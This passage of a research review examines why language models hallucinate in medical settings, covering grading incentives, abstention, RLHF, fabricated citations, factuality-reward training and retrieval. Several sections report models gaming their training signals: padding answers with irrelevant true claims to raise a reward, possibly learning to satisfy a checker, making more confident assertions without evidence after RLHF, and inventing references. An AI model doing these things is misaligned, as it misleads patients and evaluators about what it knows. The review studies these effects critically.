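Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training very simple models on 10,000 film facts and controlling how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate because the models also became less well calibrated, which the bound allows.

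They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut one model's hallucination rate by about 40%. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, improved by only 8% to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. Kalai and his co-author Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so the test was not fully independent, and nobody has repeated it on a large model with medical facts.

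Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Journal websites, CVs and other papers all repeat the details of a publication, so few publications should appear only once in the training data, yet models often make up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could train models to abstain when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to evaluate models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a drug interaction, answering scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Answering would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

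Nine of the ten influential tests examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten. Under its scoring instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If examiners want answers only from candidates who are more than t confident, they can set the penalty at t/(1 − t). A candidate with a chance c of being right then scores an average of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

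| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every row, so a model with 95% confidence in a common dose should answer under all four rules, while one with 60% confidence in a rare interaction should answer only under the first two.

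The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back where errors are serious.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and came out ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%.

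Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the fix made all four less accurate. Gemini, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted high accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the fix helped every model at every penalty. (Where there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

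Telling the models the penalty for wrong answers did not make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows what developers would gain from a fix under each scoring rule. It did not involve training models under different rules, so the claim that accuracy tests cause today's guessing is still an inference. It is plausible because developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and publish them when they release one.

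### Claims outside the theory

The theory treats every text as either valid or an error, and the scoring rules add only a third category, abstention. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy", because some errors are worse than others and a writer can be more or less unsure. The theory also does not account for how many of an answer's claims are false, and neither does whole-response scoring.

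The theory applies poorly to claims that nobody can settle. In the earlier example of the patient on apixaban, the chatbot stated that the patient's stomach lining was healthy enough for ibuprofen. Nobody can tell from the question and answer whether this is true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases that depend on context outside the prompt. Penalties have the same limitation. A grader can deduct points for calling naproxen safe, because the drug's label contradicts the claim, but has no basis for marking the claim about the stomach. If graders leave such claims unscored, a model can make them without penalty, but if they treat them all as errors, they will penalise some true statements. A developer could penalise any claim for which the model had no evidence, but that would test for evidence rather than truth, and the theorems do not cover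 it.

### Would better incentives be enough?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that rewarding models for saying "I don't know" would not stop them from stating guesses as facts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, always computes a next token. In their view, it represents which words occur together but nothing about what it does or doesn't know, so it fills gaps in its training text with plausible inventions. The reward would teach it the phrase but give it no basis for deciding when to use it. They propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the answer if the check fails, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that errors could remain even after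 perfect learning, because different parts of a network may encode different aspects of the truth.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The preprint gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated by the theorem's definition, so the bound does not apply to it.

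The SimpleQA figures also count against the claim that models have no grounds for abstaining. When told to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong. When free to abstain, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Abstaining removed about 73% of its errors but only 27% of its correct answers, so its abstentions were related to what it knew. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a database offers a firmer guarantee, but it can't guarantee claims it doesn't cover, such as those about this patient's stomach lining.

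A more practical objection is that abstaining loses correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% means withholding 52% of its correct answers. To abstain selectively, a model must be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 75% of them are right, but its confidence can't be used to tell which ones are wrong.

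For some facts, a model may be unable to tell its guesses from what it knows. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a system with limited memory that has to tell random facts from non-facts. Under a standard training objective, the best such system gives every fact and some non-facts the same high confidence, so any threshold that excluded these errors would also exclude all the facts. If language models store rare interactions this way, they will be as confident internally in some guesses as in a well-known dose, and penalising wrong answers will not help. The proof concerns an idealised system, and the share of such errors depends on how much memory it has. GPT-5-mini abstains selectively, which shows that real models can separate at least some of their guesses from what they know.

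### Disputed claims in the training text

A model may repeat falsehoods with high confidence because they appear so often in its training text. Jia and colleagues studied 12 disputed or debunked medical claims in three public collections of training text (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama). For each claim, they sampled documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together. They then used GPT-4o to classify each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither.

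Of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether vaccines cause autism, 31% supported the claim. The researchers estimate that Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that support it. The share was 66% for the claim that magnet therapy treats arthritis, 61% for the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 4% for the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

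The researchers then questioned four fairly small general models: Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct. When they asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it. When the question presupposed the claim, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% did. For models with extra medical training, the figures were 17% and 27%, so the extra training did not solve the problem.

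For three of the general models, the researchers could compare answers with the training text. None of the three denied the claims about fluoride or magnets, which had the most one-sided support. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the answers better than the number of supporting documents did, which suggests that refutations in the training text help. But the evidence is thin because twelve claims and four models give only 48 answers for each type of question, one author classified them all, and the models are old.

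Penalizing guesses would do little to reduce errors of this kind, because the model may be sure of its answer. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Training on human preferences

That later training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that people prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that these preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth. This goes too far, since a rater who knows the correct dose can mark down a wrong one. The argument is stronger for claims that a rater cannot check, because a confident answer may look better than an admission of ignorance.

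Liang and colleagues' "bullshit" index measures how little a model's assertions depend on its own estimates of the truth. They tested the effect of RLHF in simulated shopping conversations where a user asked about a product feature. The assistant had information that the product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8B, stated that the product had the feature.

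| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The largest increase came where the assistant had no information. In medicine, this would be like assuring a patient that a drug suits them without having seen their record. The model's internal estimates changed much less than its statements, so RLHF seems to have weakened the link between estimates and statements more than it made the estimates less accurate. The index rose by 0.285 on a scale of 0 to 1. Users were also happier, and more than 80% of answers got the top rating.

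Liang and colleagues also counted "unverified claims", defined as assertions without evidence or credible support. These are what this report calls unsupported claims, and some of them could be checked. After RLHF, their frequency rose by 55.6% in the shopping conversations but by only about 9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. The shopping result is probably an extreme case, because the training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction and the models were small.

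Other evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect as still debated. The effect is hard to isolate partly because most studies compare finished models, which have been through several kinds of training.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared versions of the same models saved after each stage. The main test covered three model families and used 900 questions about publications and court cases, 300 of them medical. Some questions concerned well-known works, and others concerned obscure or nonexistent ones. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the unconfirmed ones.

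On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the end of training. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning and the rate then levelled off, which suggests that preference training was not the main cause. Fine-tuning may teach a model what a well-referenced answer looks like without teaching it the literature. The low starting rate is partly misleading, because the models rarely cited anything at that stage. One model gave citations in 5% of its answers before fine-tuning and 55% after.

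In the versions with later training, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. The pattern held for medical questions.

Later training did not increase fabrication most for obscure works. Naboulsi had also predicted that it would, because a model that could not recall a source might invent one instead of stating that it could not. A simple scoring model that used only the surface features of citations still scored the further-trained versions' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A rater who counts references without opening them would therefore reward fabrication. This does not prove that raters caused the fabrication, since models that had only learned to follow instructions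 might behave the same way. Naboulsi concludes that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

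## Which models make more unsupported claims

Hallucination rates differ widely between models that answer the same medical questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted misleading details in 4,695 medical dialogues and questions about case reports, then measured each leading model's hallucination rate as the share of physician-checked criteria that its answers failed. The rates ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for the worst model.

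Such a ranking can help a hospital choose a product, but it can't show why one model makes more unsupported claims than another. The models differ in size, training text, later training and much else, and any of these could be responsible. To isolate the effect of one feature, researchers have to change it while holding the rest fixed, for instance by comparing a medical model with the general model its developers started from. Some of the evidence below comes from such controlled comparisons, and the rest from comparisons of finished products.

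### Medical training

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that general models hallucinated less often than models with extra medical training. Their paper, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. It defines a medical hallucination as output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points). The reported Mann–Whitney U of 27, out of a possible 28, means that, barring ties, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one.

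The tasks follow a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning. In these, the model must resist a wrong answer suggested in the question, recognize that none of the options is right, or reject a nonsensical question. Four test memory for PubMed, a database of medical papers. The model must produce the link for an abstract or a title, or the title for a link or an ID number. The links and ID numbers are arbitrary and any clinician would look them up, so failing the memory tasks is weak evidence of bad medical advice.

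The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial system, while the medical ones included MedGemma, which Google built on its much smaller open model Gemma 3. An earlier version of the study used even older medical models, such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, both built on Meta's early Llama models. Newer models have since replaced every general model named in either version, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

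Google's researchers made the more informative comparison, between MedGemma and Gemma 3, the model they built it from. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated both models' answers to 130 open-ended medical questions. They rated 15.4% of MedGemma's answers factually inaccurate, against 18.5% of Gemma 3's. Both models had four billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. With so few questions, the gap amounts to about four answers and could easily be chance. An outside group tested how well the same two models could tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. On the hard questions, MedGemma scored 0.50 and Gemma 3 scored 0.09.

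Medical training did not make this model worse, and it may have helped. Other medical models have done badly, perhaps because their developers fine-tuned them on too little data. *MedVH* tested models fine-tuned on small datasets to answer questions about medical images. These models did better than general models on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more, so a high score on those tasks doesn't reliably indicate how often a model hallucinates.

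Large medical models can also hallucinate about as rarely as general ones. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report by the developers of a medical model with 235 billion parameters, reports that evidence refutes 2.45% of the model's claims, compared with 2.37% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2. The 2026 evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that medical training causes hallucination. The size and age of the medical models that Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested probably explain much of the gap they found.

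### Size

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every question comes from a particular textbook paragraph, so checkers can compare each answer with a fixed source.

In the first experiment by Colelough and colleagues, Llama 70B generated a question and answer from each paragraph. Medically trained annotators, who could also see the paragraph, judged 1,090 of the 5,543 pairs (19.7%) to contain hallucination, even though the model had the source text. The definition of hallucination included irrelevant content and failure to follow instructions as well as false or fabricated statements, so 19.7% is not a rate of unsupported claims. The annotators also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top mark for "plausibility", which measured relevance to general practice. Colelough and colleagues take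 this to mean that the errors would be hard for a non-expert to spot, but it shows only that the flawed pairs were mostly on topic.

In the second experiment, eight models answered the open-ended questions, and clinicians ranked the answers and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% at one billion parameters to 9.3% at 70 billion, and the share of bad answers fell from 15.4% to 4.1%. This trend is hard to interpret because none of the six public models has close to one billion parameters, and the other two are internal systems with undisclosed designs. Llama 70B had also written the reference answers, which may have favoured the Llama model of that size.

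Clinicians tended to give better ratings to models that hallucinated less. The rank correlation between hallucination rate and usefulness was −0.71, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. With only eight models, the p-value was 0.058, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Some of the correlation also comes from the method, because the researchers derived the hallucination rates partly from the clinicians' rankings and ratings. The clinicians agreed moderately well on the labels, with a kappa of about 0.6, but hardly at all on the full ranking of the eight answers (0.06 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). These results are weak evidence that clinicians can detect unsupported claims and mark answers down for them.

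Size helped least with questions that asked for an exception or a complete list. Even at 70 billion parameters, turning a question round, so that it asked which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV, raised the hallucination rate by 6% to 9%. When the researchers asked for all the contraindications to metformin, a diabetes drug, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones. (The study counts the two faults together, although the first is an omission.)

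Gemma 3 allows a cleaner test of size because Google released it in several sizes. Sellergren and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter version answered 52.4% of MedQA's exam questions correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter version 74.9%. On MedXpertQA, a harder test, the score rose only from 11.6% to 15.7%. These results suggest that larger models contain more medical knowledge, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how many unsupported statements a model would add when writing freely to a patient.

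### Reasoning before the answer

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate less when they write out their reasoning first. In this controlled part of the study, they asked the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after correction for multiple testing. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, cutting its errors by about three-quarters.

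The researchers conclude that written reasoning lets a model check itself. That is plausible, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including its earlier reasoning, and an early step can make a hasty conclusion less likely. But the scores mainly measure whether the final answer was right. They don't show whether every statement in the reasoning had support, and a patient who reads the reasoning will also see any unsupported statements in it. Many newer models also reason before answering without being told to, so adding the phrase probably helps them less.

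Training a model to reason at greater length may make it hallucinate more. *Baichuan-M3* cites research in which deeper reasoning sometimes came with more hallucination, as models tried to satisfy complicated logical demands. So the result for step-by-step prompts can't be applied to every kind of "reasoning model".

Physicians audited the remaining errors and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, rather than to gaps in knowledge. The audit used 20 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the models had to put events in order, interpret lab results and list possible diagnoses. In one answer, a model misreported the patient's pulse as irregular. Because the models were given the records, they had more chances to reason badly than to lack a fact. Errors in answers about rare drug interactions might come mostly from gaps in knowledge.

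The paper also reports a survey of 70 clinicians, in which 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped those questions. The project page for the study's first version, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), gives 75 respondents, including researchers, and survey dates of September to December 2024. The survey shows that people working in medicine had noticed hallucinations in the models of that time, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur, partly because people who had come across them may have been more willing to take part.

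### Training against factual errors

Developers can also build claim checking into the training itself. The Baichuan-M3 team did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets a task score between 0 and 1 for how well it meets a list of medical criteria. A second system then checks its facts:

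1. A small model splits the answer into separate claims, leaving out any wrong exam options that the answer merely repeats.
2. A search agent looks for evidence in authoritative medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
3. Software groups claims that mean the same thing, so that the model can't improve its score by rephrasing a true statement several times.
4. The software gives each group a weight and calculates the factual penalty, R_fact.

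The penalty and the total reward are:

R_fact = −(weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (weight of all claims)

R = R_task + λ × R_fact

Here R_task is the task score, and λ sets how much the factual penalty counts. It depends on the task score:

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (R_task − 0.85) / 0.2))

λ is almost 0 when the task score is below 0.75 and almost 1 when it is above 0.95. The developers wanted the model to learn to write useful answers first, because a model trained with the full penalty from the beginning may learn to write very little.

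Suppose an answer has a task score of 0.90 and ten claims of equal weight, two of them refuted or uncertain. Then λ is 0.92, and the total reward is 0.90 − 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.72. An answer with a task score of 0.80 and no refuted or uncertain claims gets a reward of 0.80, so training favours the less complete answer. If the first answer's task score were 0.70, the same two claims would barely reduce its reward.

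An uncertain claim reduces the model's reward as much as a refuted one. Training this way discourages claims that nobody can confirm or refute, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't do. But the model also loses reward for true statements when the search finds no evidence for them.

The weights are less convincing. The developers intend them to make errors in the central diagnostic statements count more, but they weight each claim by how closely it resembles a sentence in the answer. This measures how directly the answer makes the claim, so a dangerous recommendation can get no more weight than a trivial remark. To save time, the system also reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meaning, and the developers acknowledge that it may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. They rely on the grouping and weighting to limit the effect of such mistakes.

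The developers compared the finished model with a version trained without the factual penalty. The task scores below come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
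| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Both kinds of fault fell by almost half, while the HealthBench score dropped by about one point. The developers claim the lowest hallucination rate for Baichuan-M3, at 3.5% compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.2, but this ranking depends on counting each uncertain claim as half an error. If only refuted claims count, GPT-5.2 has a slightly lower rate. The evaluation also used a stricter version of the checker that had supplied the reward in training, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy that checker.

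The developers then probed the model's internal knowledge about the claims it got wrong. After the training, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched that knowledge, a higher share than before. They infer that the training mainly taught the model to limit its claims to those its internal knowledge supports. They also describe the remaining errors as mostly honest mistakes, but 44.9% is less than half.

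Amatya and colleagues got much less encouraging results in October 2026, when they rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual. They applied each method to the same base model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and gave every version the same general-knowledge tests. None of the methods improved the results substantially. The table shows the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

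| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

FactGRPO and FAITH made the model answer more often, and nearly all the additional answers were wrong. FLAME reduced errors a little by making the model decline to answer more often.

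The rewards explain some of these failures. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number with support. An answer with four supported claims out of five scores 4/6 = 0.67, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 16/21 = 0.76, although the share of supported claims is the same. The model can therefore raise its reward by adding true statements that have little to do with the question, and 36% of its biographies contained some. FAITH was designed for short factual questions, and the version trained with it often answered requests for a biography with a word or a single sentence.

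Some of the methods did better under their original conditions. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME with 70 billion parameters, its biographies were even more accurate than its developers had reported, but the model became less helpful, which the developers had said would not happen. The common test used a small model and light fine-tuning, FactGRPO was trained for only a tenth of its published steps, and most of the questions were not about medicine. These results are a good reason to wait for an outside group to repeat the Baichuan-M3 experiment, but they don't refute it, because it used a far larger model and a reward designed to resist padding.

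### Willingness to abstain

Two models can get the same number of questions right but make very different numbers of false claims, because one may answer the rest wrongly while the other declines to answer them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30/40, or 75%.

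In autumn 2026 the firm reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are not specific to medicine, and they don't measure the chance that a particular answer is wrong. A model could answer 95% of questions correctly and still have a rate near 100% if it gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest instead of declining to answer. The comparison is between whole products, so it doesn't show which part of their training made the Gemini models more cautious.

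In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) told 13 models to decline medical questions if unsure, then measured how often each one declined instead of giving a wrong answer. On questions in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models scored 40% to 42%, while LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small general model, scored 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%.

Medical fine-tuning may have trained these models to answer every medical question, much as fine-tuning seems to train models to supply references. But Ghosh and colleagues did not compare the medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from, so other differences could be responsible. Their score also does not penalize a model for declining a question it could have answered, and a patient who needs to know whether to go to hospital may be worse off with a model that declines too readily.

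### Length of the answer

How many unsupported claims an answer contains depends on its length as well as on their share, as the biographies in the study by Amatya and colleagues show. The base model made 27.6 claims per biography on average, of which 15.6 lacked support. The FLAME version made 23.5, of which 12.9 lacked support. The supported share hardly changed, but someone reading FLAME's biography would meet almost three fewer unsupported claims. (Some of these may be true claims that VeriScore's web search failed to settle.)

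KnowRL's biographies averaged 29.8 claims, of which 18.5 lacked support. They contained 2.2 more claims than the base model's biographies, but 0.7 fewer supported ones.

The Baichuan-M3 paper reports a similar problem in the developers' previous medical model. Once that model met the common grading criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn the remaining points but that it was more likely to get wrong. This fits the argument that models err more on facts that rarely appear in their training text.

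None of these comparisons isolates the effect of length, because training also changes content and style. Naboulsi's requests for longer answers came closer to doing so, but that study counted only faulty citations. The FAITH version's very short answers averaged 0.6 claims per biography, so they contained few unsupported claims but also almost no information.

### Language of the question

The test by Ghosh and colleagues is better suited to comparing languages, because the same model answers matching questions in 15 of them. They based the questions on MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations. GPT-4o wrote each question in English, then used the translated pages to produce the other versions. Native speakers checked samples.

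Every model abstained least often in the four languages with the least training text: Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. The table compares them with Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, which the researchers class as having a medium amount of training text. Higher scores mean that a model more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

| Model | Russian, Vietnamese, Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali, Somali |
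|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 84.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.7% | 24.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 74.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0% | 65.5% |

Most of these models lost six to eleven points. Phi-4-mini's answers lost almost all their caution in Somali, so a hospital that tested it only in Russian would have badly misjudged its Somali answers.

The models' answers were also less stable in these four languages. In another test, the researchers mentioned a risk factor and told the model that it did not apply, which should not change the answer. They scored how similar the answers were with and without this addition, where 1 means that both have the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78 in the languages with the most training text and 0.74 in those with the least. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, scored 0.72 and 0.61.

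A model may have misunderstood a question in Hausa rather than lacked the medical fact, and some translated questions may have been unclear. GPT-4o-mini was both a tested model and a grader, and its grasp of these languages may be weaker. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

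## What retrieval, citations and quotations change

Many products that use retrieval also attach citations to their answers, and some quote the passage behind a claim. For the patient on apixaban, this would help with the claim about bleeding, because the system could retrieve the warning on the naproxen label and the patient could open the same label to check it. It would not help with a claim about the patient's stomach lining, which no label describes.

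Even when documents can settle a claim, the answer may go wrong at several points. The system may fetch the wrong document, or the model may cite an article that doesn't exist. If the article exists, it may not support the claim, or the quotation from it may cover only half the sentence. A claim may also match its source exactly, but the source may be an advertisement. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reduces these problems to three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Readers can often settle only the first question from an ordinary list of citations, and not always reliably.

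### Fetching the right text

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual retrieval set-up. Software cuts the source texts into chunks and converts each chunk and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Older systems rank texts by the words they share with the question. A third method shows a language model a short summary of every section and lets it choose which sections to use.

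*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on four American guidelines covering heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions, each from a known subsection, and a search succeeded if it returned that subsection. When each method could return five sections, word matching succeeded for 72.5% of questions and number matching for 79.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing from summaries, succeeded for 91.9% and returned only 4.2 sections on average. A weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, succeeded for 70.7% with the same method.

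Failing to retrieve the right section does not always matter, because another section may contain the same advice. But if none of the retrieved text answers the question, the model has to abstain or answer from memory. If it answers from memory and cites a neighbouring section, the answer can look as if it came from that section.

A system that searches the open web is also limited by which documents it can reach. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), chatbots' scientific content is typically limited to openly available articles, which make up 30% to 50% of published studies. A chatbot may therefore miss a trial that settles a question because it is behind a paywall.

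### References that do not exist

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models, with web search off, for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. The prompt required exactly ten recent references per topic and told the models not to invent any. Two specialists looked up all 300 references and found that 85 (28.3%) did not exist. Requiring exactly ten probably raised the rate, because a model that could produce only six suitable real references could not follow both instructions.

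In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested the model in conditions closer to ordinary use. They turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 and asked for supporting references. Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.1%) were classed as invented. The study counted any article missing from PubMed as invented, so a few may be real. ChatGPT could search the web but didn't have to, and nobody recorded when it did. The 7.1% is therefore a rate for ChatGPT as a whole and doesn't show how much retrieval helped.

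In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put ten questions from parents to five systems in April 2025. Hypospadias is a malformation of the penis that surgeons usually repair in early childhood. One system was OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, and all 47 of its citations were real.

| Study | Web search | Model | References | Invented |
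|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | Off | DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Off | GPT-5.3 | 100 | 27% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Off | Grok-4 | 100 | 50% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Available | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | 7% |
| Kang and colleagues | Free version, default settings | OpenEvidence | 47 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues | Free version, default settings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 0% |
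| Kang and colleagues | Free version, default settings | ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 15% |
| Kang and colleagues | Free version, default settings | Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 24% |
| Kang and colleagues | Free version, default settings | DeepSeek | 39 | 33% |

These rates can't be used to rank models across studies. DeepSeek has one of the lowest rates in the table and one of the highest, but the versions, topics and prompts differed. Gemini's rate of zero is less impressive than it seems, because 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of guidelines without details. A model that names only "the European guidelines" gives the reader little to check and has no chance to invent an article.

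How the user asks for sources also matters. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea to three models without web search. They then asked each model for the "specific external references used", although the models had answered from memory and used none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. The other two gave references every time, and the reported share of invented references per question ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even the real references were not sources in the ordinary sense, because the models produced them after answering.

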